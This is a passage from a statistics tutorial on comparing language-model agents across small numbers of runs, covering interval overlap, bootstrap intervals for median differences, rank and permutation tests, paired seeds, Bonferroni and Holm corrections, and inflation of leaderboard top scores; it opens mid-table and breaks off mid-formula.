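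| Qwen 3.8 Max | 89.4 | 51.0 | 53.0 to 125.9 |
| GLM 5.2 | 55.7 | 30.9 | 33.6 to 77.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.5 | 27.6 | 32.8 to 72.3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 48.0 | 31.1 | 25.7 to 70.2 |
| MiniMax M3 | 43.1 | 35.2 | 17.9 to 68.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 40.8 | 46.1 | 7.8 to 73.8 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 20.9 | 27.9 | 0.9 to 40.8 |

The intervals for Opus 4.6 and GLM 5.2 overlap by about $7,500, but their means differ by $37,324. Dividing each standard deviation by √10 gives standard errors of $10,043 and $9,778. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about $14,000. The difference is 2.66 times its standard error, and p is about 0.016. Cumming's rule leads to the same conclusion, because the overlap is only a third of an arm. The data are therefore fairly good evidence that Opus 4.6 does better on average in this market.

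The intervals for Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3.8 Max also overlap, but the models' means differ by only $3,643, with a standard error of about $19,000. The data are compatible with Opus 4.6 being about $44,000 better on average or $37,000 worse, so they don't establish either a difference or equality. The true gap could be as large as the one between Opus 4.6 and GLM 5.2, but Qwen 3.8 Max's runs vary too much for ten of them to show whether it is.

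Treating overlap as equality also leads to a contradiction. In the sequence Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Opus 4.8, GLM 5.2 and MiniMax M2.5, each model's interval overlaps with the next one's. If overlapping models were equal, the best model would be equal to the worst, although its mean is nine times as high.

The 15 models form 105 pairs. The intervals are separate in 53 pairs and overlap in 52. *Welch's t-test*, which compares two means without assuming equal spreads, can be calculated from the means and standard deviations in the table. It gives p below 0.05 for all 53 separate pairs and for 21 of the overlapping ones, so a reader who relied on the overlap rule would miss 21 of the 74 significant differences. Cumming's half-arm rule identifies 18 of those 21 and wrongly flags none of the other 31 overlapping pairs.

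These counts are for comparing the methods and are not a final list of real differences between models. If all 15 models were identical, about five of the 105 tests would still give p below 0.05 by chance.

### When separate intervals aren't safe

All 53 pairs with separate intervals were significant because Business Arena reports means with t-intervals. When two independent 95% t-intervals don't overlap, Welch's test always gives p below 0.05. People who warn against the overlap rule therefore often add that separate intervals are safe, but this can be false for medians from a few runs, because their intervals are not a fixed number of standard errors wide.

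Suppose two configurations are identical and a study runs each three times. The interval for each median goes from the lowest run to the highest, so the intervals separate only if all three runs of one configuration score higher than all three of the other. There are 20 equally likely ways to split the six scores between the two configurations. In two of these, one configuration has the three highest scores, so the intervals separate by chance in 10% of studies.

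The same counting works for larger studies, using the percentile interval for each number of runs.

| Runs per configuration | Ends of each interval | Chance that two identical configurations have separate intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Lowest and highest | 10% |
| 4 | Lowest and highest | 2.9% |
| 5 | Lowest and highest | 0.8% |
| 7 | Second and sixth | 2.9% |
| 8 | Second and seventh | 1.0% |
| 9 | Second and eighth | 0.3% |
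| 10 | Third and eighth, or slightly wider | At most 2.3% |
| 11 | Third and ninth | 0.9% |

With large samples of normal scores, analysed using means, two identical models would have separate intervals about 0.6% of the time. This risk rises between five and seven runs because the interval no longer includes the lowest and highest runs. The risk exceeds the usual 5% only in studies with three runs per model, but these are common. In a study of eight identical models with three runs each, an average of 2.8 of the 28 pairs would have separate intervals.

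Intervals are more likely to separate by chance if two configurations have the same true median but very different spreads. If one configuration barely varies, its interval is close to a single point at the true median, and the two intervals separate almost whenever the other interval misses that point. Such a miss happens in 25% of studies with three runs, 6.25% with five and 12.5% with seven. Shi and colleagues' simulated online shop has such contrasts in spread.

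With five runs, separate intervals are strong evidence that the two configurations differ in some way. *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (2026) compared three ways of governing a simulated group of agents, with five runs of each. On four measures, including fairness and autonomy, every run under the governed system scored higher than every run under the unconstrained one. The paper reports p = 0.0079 for each measure, which is the 0.8% in the table (2 of 252 equally likely arrangements).

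The drawback of this low error rate is that one unusual run can make two five-run intervals overlap. In the simulated market of Fan and colleagues, Qwen3.7-Max's worst run is enough to make its range overlap with Qwen3.6-Plus's.

Similarly, shop A's interval, [4, 143], contains shop C's, [88, 131], although four of A's five runs scored below C's lowest run. Without the run of 143, A's highest score would be 60, and the two ranges would not overlap.

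The intervals for shops B and C overlap between 88 and 95 because one of B's runs beat one of C's. C's run was higher in the other 24 of the 25 possible pairings. If B and C were identical, a result at least this lopsided in either direction would have a probability of 4/252, or 1.6%. The data are therefore good evidence that C tends to score higher, even though the intervals overlap.

### How papers use the overlap rule

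*Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) uses the rule correctly. It estimates the ability of language models on a set of mathematics problems and plots a 95% interval for each. It concludes that one model is better than another if the lower end of its interval is above the upper end of the other's, and it draws no conclusion if the intervals overlap. This method misses some real differences, but with accurate standard errors it rarely reports false ones.

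A cell biology paper, *Cyclin B1 scaffolds MAD1 at the kinetochore corona*, applies the same rule to medians, stating that separate 95% intervals mean p < 0.05 and citing Cumming's work on means, proportions and correlations. Extending the rule to medians is reasonable for large samples, but an agent study that did so with three runs per model would wrongly find a difference between two identical models 10% of the time.

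Overlap is especially uninformative when two models attempt the same tasks. *XREPOTEST* (Le Quang, Cao Van et al., 2026) tested how well language models write unit tests, which are short programs that check whether a piece of code works. In one setting for the programming language Rust, Claude 4.5 Sonnet passed 21.2% of the time (interval [18.6, 23.8]) and GPT-5.2 passed 17.9% (interval [15.5, 20.4]). The intervals overlap, and treating the two results as independent gives p of about 0.08.

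Le Quang and colleagues also used *McNemar's test*, which counts only the tasks that one model passed and the other failed. It gave p = 0.0013, because tasks that were easy or hard for both models no longer added noise. The paper treats separate intervals as evidence of a difference and says that close scores "may be statistically indistinguishable", which is suitably cautious. Where the intervals and McNemar's test disagree, the test is the better guide because it compares the models on the same tasks.

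*MedSPOT* (Shakeel and colleagues, 2026) makes a less careful comparison. It tested whether models could click the right buttons in medical imaging software, using 216 tasks of a few steps each. It calls the ranking of two models "not statistically significant" because their intervals, [28.97, 41.13] and [24.30, 37.38], overlap. The overlap doesn't establish this, though the conclusion is plausible, since treating the two results as independent gives a p-value of about 0.35. All the models attempted the same tasks, so a paired test would have been more sensitive.

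The interval of the top model, GUI-Actor, is [36.92, 50.00], which overlaps with both intervals above, although Shakeel and colleagues also state that it doesn't overlap with any other. If the two models' results are treated as independent, GUI-Actor's lead over the second-placed Qwen3-VL has a p-value of about 0.07.

A more serious problem is that GUI-Actor could suggest five click positions at each step and needed only one to be right, while the other models had one attempt. With one attempt, GUI-Actor completed 28.0% of tasks, compared with 35.1% for Qwen3-VL. Bootstrapping the tasks can't reveal this problem because every resample uses the same unequal rules.

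*Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown, 2008) uses an even stricter overlap rule. It compares eleven algorithms in repeated two-player games, with 13,200 runs for each algorithm. For each type of game, it lists as "best" the algorithm with the highest average reward and any others whose intervals overlap with that algorithm's. One of these lists contains seven of the eleven.

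Their bootstrap drew only half as many runs as the data contained, to keep the resamples varied. Halving the number of runs multiplies the standard error of a mean by √2, so the intervals are about 41% too wide. Under the overlap rule, two intervals of equal width then separate only when p is below about 0.0001. The lists may therefore include algorithms that a direct test would show to be worse.

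This probably didn't affect the overall comparison between the top two algorithms, which had average rewards of 0.714 and 0.710. Zawadzki and colleagues report that random play, at 0.480, was within one standard deviation of the leader, so the standard deviation was at least 0.23. If it was similar for both algorithms, the gap of 0.004 is at most about 1.4 standard errors.

The rule is riskiest when it is used to claim that two things are equally good. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) examined whether an audio language model could rate voice conversations as well as people do. It compared the correlation between the model's ratings and human ratings with the correlation between different human raters' ratings. The intervals for the two correlations overlapped on seven of eight rating dimensions, and the paper treats this as parity between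 the model and a human rater.

This reverses the burden of proof, because smaller studies have wider intervals, which make parity easier to find. For the handling of accents and dialects, the interval was [−0.01, 0.29] between humans and [−0.12, 0.17] between the model and humans. Both include zero, so the data don't clearly show that even the human raters agreed with one another.

To support a claim of parity, the researchers would have to decide in advance how large a difference they could tolerate, then show that the confidence interval for the difference stays within that limit. A bootstrap can produce such an interval from repeated simulation runs, as *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does with five runs per condition.

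## Estimating the difference between two configurations directly

To compare two configurations, researchers need an interval for the difference between them, and the bootstrap can produce one with little extra work. The steps for shops B and C are as follows.

1. Draw five of C's scores with replacement and take their median.
2. Separately, draw five of B's scores with replacement and take their median.
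3. Subtract B's median from C's.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 many times, usually 10,000. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences are the ends of the interval.

One repetition might draw 88, 97, 104, 104 and 131 for C (median 104) and 48, 71, 83, 83 and 95 for B (median 83), which gives a difference of 21.

### Exact intervals for the three shops

With five runs, each resampled median is one of the five observed scores, so only 25 differences are possible. The probability of each difference is the product of the probabilities of its two medians, which we already know. The smallest difference, C minus B, is −7, which requires C's median to be its worst run (88) and B's to be its best (95). Each has a probability of 5.8%, so both occur in 0.3% of resamples. The next two differences are 2 and 5, with a probability of 1.5% each. The cumulative probabilities are therefore 0.3%, 1.8% and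 3.3%, which puts the 2.5th percentile at 5. Counting down from the largest difference in the same way puts the 97.5th percentile at 65.

| Comparison | Gap between medians | 95% bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|
| C minus B | 33 | [5, 65] |
| C minus A | 52 | [−39, 100] |
| B minus A | 19 | [−72, 67] |

The interval for C minus B lies above zero, even though the separate intervals for B and C overlap. B would match C only if B's runs were unusually good and C's were unusually bad, which rarely happens at the same time.

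C's lead over A is larger than its lead over B but less certain, because of A's best run, which scored 143. In 5.8% of resamples, A's median is 143, which is higher than any of C's scores, so the difference is negative. The interval cuts off only 2.5% at each end, so it includes some of these negative values. If A's best run had scored 80, the interval would be [24, 100]. Extra runs of A would therefore reduce this uncertainty more than extra runs of C. A also accounts for about 90% of the estimated variance of the difference between the two means.

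### How often the interval is wrong

These intervals have the usual faults of the bootstrap in small samples. They can't extend beyond the range of differences between observed runs, and their actual error rate can differ from 5%. For odd numbers of runs, we can calculate how often the interval excludes zero when the two configurations are identical, because this depends only on how the runs rank.

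| Runs per configuration | Separate intervals don't overlap | Interval for the difference excludes zero |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| 7 | 2.9% | 4.1% |

With five or seven runs, estimating the difference directly uses the data better than checking whether the two confidence intervals overlap, and the error rate stays below 5%. With three runs, it has no advantage, because the interval for the difference excludes zero only if every run of one configuration beats every run of the other.

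As with separate intervals, these rates rise if the configurations have the same true median but very different spreads. With three runs, they reach 25% if one configuration hardly varies.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019) simulated several tests in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* and concluded that nobody should use a bootstrap test with fewer than 50 runs per algorithm, because it finds too many differences that don't exist. Their earlier paper, *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), had set the minimum at 20.

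Their bootstrap subtracts means, for which the warning is justified. With five normally distributed runs each, a percentile interval for the difference between two identical configurations excludes zero about 12% of the time, and with ten runs about 8%. The warning doesn't apply to medians, for which the rate with five runs is 3.2%.

### Rank tests and the probability of superiority

The *Mann–Whitney test*, a rank test, is a useful check because it needs no resampling. It compares every run of one configuration with every run of the other and counts how often the first scores higher. If B and C were identical, all 252 ways of dividing the ten ranked scores between them would be equally likely. The p-value is the share of these divisions in which the count is at least as lopsided as the observed one, in either direction.

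The share of pairings won also estimates the *probability of superiority*, the chance that a random run of one configuration beats a random run of the other. Ties count as half a win.

| Comparison | Pairings won | Probability of superiority | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| C against B | 24 of 25 | 96% | 0.016 |
| C against A | 20 of 25 | 80% | 0.15 |
| B against A | 18 of 25 | 72% | 0.31 |

The Mann–Whitney test and the bootstrap agree on whether there is a difference in all three comparisons, and with five runs per configuration they always will. At that sample size, the bootstrap interval for the difference in medians excludes zero exactly when one configuration wins at least 23 of the 25 pairings, and the Mann–Whitney test gives p below 0.05 in the same cases. Only the bootstrap also estimates the size of the difference.

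A *permutation test* uses the same 252 arrangements but can take the sizes of the scores into account. It recalculates a chosen summary, such as the difference in means, for every arrangement. For C against A, 22 of the 252 arrangements give a difference in means at least as large as the observed 48, so p is 0.087. This is lower than the rank test's 0.15 because the difference in means takes into account how far most of A's runs fell below C's, but neither p-value is strong evidence of a difference.

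The Mann–Whitney test compares whole distributions, although it is often described as a test of medians. Suppose that D and E both have a true median of 70. Half of D's runs end just under 70, and most of the rest end far above it. Half of E's runs end near zero, and the rest end just over 70. D would then beat E in nearly 75% of pairings. With enough runs, the test would detect this difference even though the medians are equal. The difference is real and matters to anyone choosing between D and E.

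Colas and colleagues found the same thing in their simulations. When they compared a symmetric distribution with a skewed one that had the same median, the Mann–Whitney test reported a difference far too often, and larger samples made this worse. They count these results as false positives, which is right if the claim is about medians, but the results may be correct detections if the claim is that one agent tends to outscore another.

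The probability of superiority is easy to understand, but it ignores the size of a win, so an agent that earns a dollar more every time scores 100%. Agarwal and colleagues recommend a version averaged over many tasks, which they call the probability of improvement. They applied it to Procgen, a set of 16 video games, using ten runs per game. They compared only pairs of algorithms where a paper had claimed the newer one was better. Several of these claimed improvements had a probability of only 50% to 70%, and one had 40% to 50%.

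An interval for this probability needs care when one configuration wins every pairing, because every resample then gives 100% and the bootstrap interval has zero width. The same happens with a failure rate when no run fails.

### The smallest p-value a study can reach

A permutation or rank test can't give a p-value smaller than the share of arrangements as extreme as complete separation, however large the difference is. A two-sided test has two such arrangements, one in each direction. The table also covers the *sign-flip test*, the equivalent for paired runs. If the two configurations in a pair are interchangeable, the difference between them is equally likely to be positive or negative. The test therefore tries every combination of signs for the differences and counts how often the total is at least as far from zero as the observed total.

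| Runs per configuration | Smallest p, unpaired | Smallest p, paired |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2/20 = 0.10 | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| 4 | 2/70 = 0.029 | 2/16 = 0.125 |
| 5 | 2/252 = 0.008 | 2/32 = 0.0625 |
| 6 | 2/924 = 0.002 | 2/64 = 0.031 |
| 10 | 2/184,756 = 0.00001 | 2/1,024 = 0.002 |

A study with three runs per model can't reach a p-value of 0.05 with an unpaired two-sided test, even if one model makes a large profit in every run and the other always goes bankrupt. A paired two-sided test needs at least six pairs. A researcher who predicted the direction in advance can use a one-sided test, which halves the smallest possible p-value, so three unpaired runs per model can reach exactly 0.05.

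When there are too many arrangements to list, software shuffles the labels at random several thousand times. The p-value calculation should then count the observed arrangement along with the shuffled ones. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026) does this with 5,000 shuffles, so its smallest possible p-value is 1/5,001, or about 0.0002.

Leaving out the observed arrangement can make a permutation test unreliable in a small study. Colas and colleagues advise against permutation tests with fewer than ten runs because theirs produced too many false positives in very small samples. With three runs each and a true gap of half a standard deviation, their test found a difference in 12% of simulations, although an exact test can never find one at that size. They probably didn't count the observed arrangement. With the correct count, the test's false positive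 rate can't exceed its stated level when the configurations are identical, however few runs there are.

### Narrow intervals from five runs

*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* bootstraps the difference between two configurations of a simulated society. In the simulation, GovSim, three agents fish from a shared stock for up to twelve months. The remaining fish double each month, up to 100 units, and the run ends early if the stock collapses. The researchers added to each agent's prompt a statement about how the agents regard, trust or influence one another. They compared runs in which all these relations were positive with runs in which all were negative.

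Four models and three types of relation gave twelve comparisons, with five runs per condition. Five runs have 3,125 possible resamples if order counts, so each comparison has about 9.8 million pairs of resamples. The researchers calculated the difference for every pair, which removes the noise of random resampling. Ten of the twelve intervals lay entirely above zero, in favour of positive relations. The other two, both from Qwen3-32B, included zero, with differences of +24.7 [−13.7, +63.4] and −21.1 [−52.3, +15.8].

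Some of the ten intervals are very narrow. For GPT-4.1-mini with statements about influence, the difference was 78.1 points out of a possible 100, with an interval of [+76.7, +81.1]. The share of runs that last all twelve months contributes 25 points to the score and everything else contributes 75, so a gap of 78 is possible only if survival differed between the two conditions. If one run in either condition had differed from the other four in whether it survived, the survival share alone would have made the interval about 15 points wide. All five runs with positive relations must therefore have survived, and all five with negative relations must have collapsed.

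This is strong evidence about the direction of the effect, since complete separation with five runs each gives p = 0.008, though a set of twelve comparisons calls for a stricter threshold. The interval's precision is less believable, because no resample of five surviving runs contains a collapse. As with shop C's failure rate, a true collapse rate as high as 40% is still plausible. Even at a rate of 20%, a third of five-run studies would have no collapses. The true difference would then be about 62 points, far outside the interval, assuming that a collapsed run scores about the same under either kind of prompt. For results like these, the counts of surviving runs (five of five compared with none of five) are more informative than the interval.

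The wider intervals are still too narrow, because they are percentile intervals for a difference between what are in effect two averages of five runs. A t-interval would be at least 30% wider. For LLaMA-3.3-70B-Instruct, the lower ends of the three intervals lie between 7.7 and 8.8, and widening the intervals by that much would bring those ends down to about zero. These three results are therefore weaker than the count of ten out of twelve suggests.

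The comparison also doesn't show whether positive statements are better than none. The researchers tested this separately and found that it depended on the model. In five-agent games, for example, GPT-4.1 scored about the same with positive statements as with none.

### When pairing runs helps

If both configurations ran in the same set of worlds, the analyst can subtract their scores within each world and analyse the differences. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the gain for n pairs:

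variance of the paired estimate = variance of the unpaired estimate − (2/n) × covariance

The covariance measures how much the two configurations' scores rise and fall together from one seed to the next. If both sets of scores have the same spread and their correlation is ρ, an unpaired study needs 1/(1 − ρ) times as many runs as a paired study to estimate the difference with the same precision. With a correlation of 0.5, it needs twice as many.

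Sharma measured this in a simulated economy in which a government and 100 households learn by trial and error. The study compared governments that could pay a universal basic income with governments that couldn't, using 22 seeds for each. The correlations between the two ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. When the government aimed for both growth and equality, basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, by 0.039. The paired interval for the change was [−0.052, −0.027], while the unpaired interval from the same 44 runs was [−0.097, 0.018].

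Pairing runs by seed is unlikely to work as well in LLM simulations. In Sharma's simulator, the seed fixes everything random, including how the agents learn, and the economy seems to settle into the same kind of tax regime with or without the basic income. In an LLM simulation, the models' text still varies when the seed is fixed. Two runs with the same seed in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (2026), a simulation of traders, can therefore differ even before the event under study occurs. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses ten paired seeds per condition for its main model and notes that they control random incidents and market noise but not the provider's sampling. It therefore relies on counts of events and differences between matched runs rather than averages across runs with tight intervals.

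Pairing also has a drawback in small studies. With five pairs, a paired analysis estimates the spread from only five differences, while an unpaired analysis uses all ten scores. The multiplier for a 95% t-interval is 2.78 with five pairs and 2.31 with two separate groups of five, so pairing narrows the interval only if the correlation is above about 0.3, or just over 0.1 with ten pairs. In the earlier invented example, the correlation between runs in the same world was 0.31, so pairing five runs would barely narrow the interval. The sign-flip test's p-value also can't go below 0.0625 with five pairs, while an unpaired test's can reach 0.008.

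The correlation can even be negative, as when a cold winter helps an agent that tends to stock heaters and hurts one that tends to stock fans. Pairing then increases the variance of the difference, and an unpaired analysis of the same runs would give an interval that is too narrow. Researchers should choose the analysis that matches the design, and do so before seeing whether the paired or unpaired version gives the smaller p-value.

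Paired runs must also have more in common with each other than with other runs. In Business Arena, all runs share one world seed, so pairing the third run of one model with the third run of another would be arbitrary. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026) draws the seeds for all its conditions from a shared pool, but some conditions have nine seeds and others only six. A paired comparison between a nine-seed condition and a six-seed one can use at most the six seeds they share.

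For medians, pairing changes the quantity being estimated as well as the precision of the estimate. The mean of the differences always equals the difference between the means, but the median of the differences can differ from the difference between the medians. The following scores are invented.

| World | F | G | G minus F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 | +2 |
| 2 | 20 | 22 | +2 |
| 3 | 30 | 32 | +2 |
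| 4 | 40 | 5 | −35 |
| 5 | 50 | 6 | −44 |

The median of the within-world differences is +2, in favour of G. But F's median is 30 and G's is 12, so the difference between the medians is −18, in favour of F. Similarly, G wins in three of the five worlds, but in only 6 of the 25 possible pairings of an F run with a G run. Someone who wants to know which agent would do better in a typical world needs the within-world figures, while someone comparing typical outcomes needs the two medians.

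A paired bootstrap can give an interval for either quantity, as long as each resample draws whole worlds and keeps both scores from each. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues resample their 100 programming tasks this way. For run length and cost, they calculate each configuration's median on the drawn tasks and then take the ratio of the two medians. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) has five repeats of each of its 40 tax cases, so it combines the repeats into one figure per case before resampling the cases.

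### Sharing the model's own randomness

Researchers who host their models can go further and sample tokens from both models using the same random numbers. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) do this at each step in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, so two models pick the same token whenever they assign the same probabilities to the next token. This changes how the models' answers are paired but leaves each model's distribution of answers the same. On standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, it reduced the number of samples needed for a comparison by up to 75%.

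Corvelo Benz and colleagues expect the method to work best for similar models, such as two versions fine-tuned from the same original. Their basic version also requires the models to share a vocabulary. The method probably would not help in a year-long business simulation, because the same random numbers no longer lead to the same text once two agents have taken different actions.

They also found that when judges compare the answers of three or more models in pairs, sharing randomness can change the ranking, even with unlimited samples. As the example of F and G shows, this can happen because the share of wins depends on which runs are paired. A paper that reports a win rate should therefore state how it paired the runs.

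### Intervals or significance tests

Researchers disagree about whether a comparison needs a significance test. Agarwal and colleagues recommend intervals for the differences between scores and advise against tests. They object that a test divides results into significant and not significant, and that readers misinterpret both. A result that isn't significant doesn't show there is no difference, and with enough data even a trivial difference becomes significant.

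Colas and colleagues take the opposite view, that researchers should support any claim that one algorithm is better than another with a statistical test. They want researchers to choose the number of runs in advance to give the study an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the expected size. They prefer Welch's t-test, but with a threshold stricter than 0.05, such as 0.01, because skewed scores raised the test's false positive rate to about 10% in some of their simulations.

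The two positions differ less in practice than they seem to, because many researchers use intervals as tests. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues, for example, call a change significant when its interval excludes zero, or one for a ratio. This rule sorts results into two groups, as a p-value threshold does, and its error rate depends on how accurate the interval is.

The bootstrap interval and the sign-flip test can disagree when runs are paired. If one configuration wins in all five shared worlds, every resample of the five differences is positive, so the bootstrap interval always lies above zero. The sign-flip test gives p = 0.0625, because with two identical configurations, one or the other would win all five worlds in one study out of sixteen. Mouseli and Moayedi warn of this conflict, which can also arise in large studies if the event of interest is rare. They use the intervals as their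 main summary and report sign-flip tests beside them. When the aim is to rule out chance, the test is safer with so small a sample, provided that its assumption of interchangeable configurations is reasonable.

A p-value alone, however, does not measure the size of a difference. The interval of [−39, 100] for C against A shows that the five runs are compatible with a very large advantage for C, but a reader who saw only the p-value of 0.15 could easily conclude that there was no difference. Low power makes such results common. In simulations by Colas and colleagues with five normally distributed runs per algorithm and a true gap of one standard deviation, Welch's test detected the difference only 27% of the time and the Mann–Whitney test 21%.

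Several agent studies report both bootstrap intervals and permutation tests. Huynh and colleagues compute them over whole games, and the VAT study computes them over tax cases. The VAT study counts one configuration as materially better only if the interval for the difference in accuracy lies above zero and the average difference is at least 0.2 times the standard deviation of the differences between cases. The second condition addresses the objection that trivial differences can be significant.

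## Comparing many models at once

A researcher who tests all 105 pairs of 15 equally good models at the 5% level can expect to find about five false differences. The chance of finding at least one is about 82%, assuming the estimates are roughly normal and equally precise.

The *Bonferroni correction* keeps the chance of at least one false positive at 5% or less by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. With 105 tests, the threshold becomes 0.05/105, or about 0.0005. *Holm's correction* offers the same guarantee and finds at least as many differences. It sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/105, the next with 0.05/104 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

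The three invented shops form three pairs, so the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0167. The rank test for C against B gives a p-value of 0.0159, which just passes, and the other two pairs fail. Adding a fourth shop would make six pairs and lower the threshold to 0.0083, so C's lead over B would fail too, although none of their runs had changed. The threshold is stricter because a researcher who is ready to report whichever of six pairs looks best has more chances to report a false difference. The number of tests in the correction should therefore match the number of claims the researcher was prepared to make.

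### When a correction puts significance out of reach

A correction can lower the threshold below the smallest p-value that a rank test can give. Five configurations form ten pairs, so the Bonferroni threshold is 0.005. With five runs per configuration, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0079. Holm's correction doesn't help, because its first step uses the same threshold.

| Configurations | Pairs | Bonferroni threshold | Fewest runs each that can reach it |
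|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.0167 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.005 | 6 |
| 8 | 28 | 0.0018 | 7 |
| 15 | 105 | 0.0005 | 8 |
| 39 | 741 | 0.00007 | 9 |

The easiest remedy is to make fewer comparisons and choose them before seeing any scores. If a team only wants to know whether four new scaffolds beat the current one, it needs four tests instead of ten. The threshold is then 0.0125, which a test with five runs per scaffold can reach. If the team instead waits for the scores and compares the other scaffolds with the top scorer, it has to correct for all ten comparisons, because any of the five could have come top.

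Another remedy is to do more runs, and they don't have to be spread evenly. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind and Kaggle schedule matches between 39 models in ten games. Their software fits a *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each model a strength rating and predicts the result of a match from the difference between two ratings. Results against shared opponents therefore help rank two models that have rarely played each other. Once the ratings show with more than 95% confidence which of two models is stronger, the software schedules fewer matches between them.

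Pairs of models within 40 rating points of each other, where the stronger model should score about 56%, played 95.6% of their maximum number of matches. Pairs at least 500 points apart played 15.5%. In the eight two-player games, the total number of matches was 61.9% lower than if every pair had played the maximum.

Pooling information this way assumes that one number can summarise a model's strength. That assumption fails if model A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A. The confidence figure is also unsuitable as a p-value, because the software checks it repeatedly and cuts back once it is high. Plomecka and colleagues use it only to guide scheduling.

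### Why the top score is too high

If ten configurations are equally good, the one with the luckiest runs will come first, and its score will probably be too high. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the average size of this error as the standard error multiplied by the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, where N is the number of configurations. That maximum is 0.56 for two configurations, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 1.74 for fifteen. If a shop's balances have a standard deviation of 30, the median of five runs has a standard error of about 16, and the highest median among ten equally good shops will be about 25 too high on average.

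Choosing the top scorer from many configurations favors erratic ones. In the paper's example, ten bidders estimate the value of the same item and the highest estimate wins. A bidder who always estimates correctly wins only if the other nine all guess too low, which happens about once in 500 contests. A perfectly consistent agent would be just as unlikely to rank first against nine equally good but erratic ones. In Business Arena, the leader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also has the largest standard deviation of the 15 models. Its mean is therefore more likely to be inflated than that of a steadier model such as Fable 5, though this doesn't show that its lead is luck.

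Top scores are also inflated on benchmarks with hundreds of tasks. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated the inflation on 14 benchmarks at 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, two of 173 entries shared the lead at 79.2%, and the estimated inflation was 0.9 points. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

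To estimate the inflation, Xu and colleagues repeatedly drew about 270 of the 500 tasks with replacement, ranked the entries on each draw, and measured how far the winner's score on that draw exceeded its score on the full set. They then rescaled the average excess to 500 tasks. An ordinary bootstrap would draw 500 tasks and treat chance gaps between equal models as real, but smaller draws add enough noise to hide those gaps. The method needs many tasks, so it doesn't work for a study with five runs.

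Real differences between models reduce the inflation in the leader's mean, because a model can then lead by being better. The standard errors in Business Arena are around $12,000, so if all 15 models were equally good, the leader's mean would be about $21,000 too high on average. But Pan and colleagues attribute 94.4% of the variance in their ten-run means to lasting differences between models. *Decision System Engineering* multiplies the $21,000 by the square root of the remaining 5.6%, which gives about $5,000.

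An analyst can also correct each model separately by *shrinkage*, which pulls every mean towards the overall average and pulls noisy means harder:

corrected mean = overall average + [τ² / (τ² + SE²)] × (observed mean − overall average)

Here SE is the model's standard error and τ is the standard deviation of the true means, about $50,000 in Business Arena. The overall average is about $94,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro's mean falls from $188,000 to $174,000, GPT-5.6 Sol's from $169,000 to $163,000 and Fable 5's from $164,000 to $161,000. The order stays the same, but Gemini's lead over Fable 5 shrinks from $24,000 to $13,000. The calculation assumes the true means are roughly normal, which is hard to check with 15 models.

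A researcher can get an unbiased score for the leading model by running it again and reporting only the new runs, because luck in the original runs doesn't affect them. Averaging the old and new runs together would bring back part of the inflation that comes from scoring the leader on the same runs used to choose it. At CoffeeBench's average of $124 a run, five new runs would cost about $620. To estimate the size of the lead, the researcher would also need new runs of the runner-up.

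A researcher with enough data can split it instead. Xu and colleagues did this to test their correction, choosing the leader on half of a benchmark's tasks and rescoring it on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the leader's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

### Reporting the best of several runs

Some papers report each configuration's best run, which makes the inflation much worse. If scores are normally distributed, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the true mean, and the best of ten is 1.54 above. A configuration therefore looks better just because it was run more often.

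Choosing the configuration with the best single run combines both kinds of selection. With ten equal configurations and five runs each, the best of the 50 runs is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the true mean, while the highest of the ten configuration means is on average only 0.69 standard deviations above it. In the three-shop example, ranking by best run puts A first with 143, although A has the lowest median and mean.

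Agarwal and colleagues found a case where this probably reversed a published result. Papers on learning to play Atari games usually report the score at the end of training, but the paper on the CURL algorithm used a procedure similar to taking the maximum. CURL appeared to beat an older algorithm, DER. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it did far better than CURL's published results.

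The best of several runs is a fair measure if the user can make several attempts and keep the best, as with code that automated tests can check. It is not a fair measure for running a real shop, because the owner can't go back and choose the most profitable year. A study that reports the best run needs the same number of attempts for every configuration. It also needs several sets of attempts, because one set of five gives only one observation of "best of five".

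### A stable ranking with unresolved neighbours

Pan and colleagues checked whether a few exceptional runs determined their ranking of 15 models. They randomly divided each model's ten runs into two sets of five, ranked the models on each set, and compared the two rankings, repeating this 50,000 times. The average *Spearman rank correlation*, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.898. The same three models led both rankings in 98.7% of the splits.

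This is good evidence for the broad order, but the correlation says little about neighbours. For 15 models, the formula is

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared changes in rank) / 3,360

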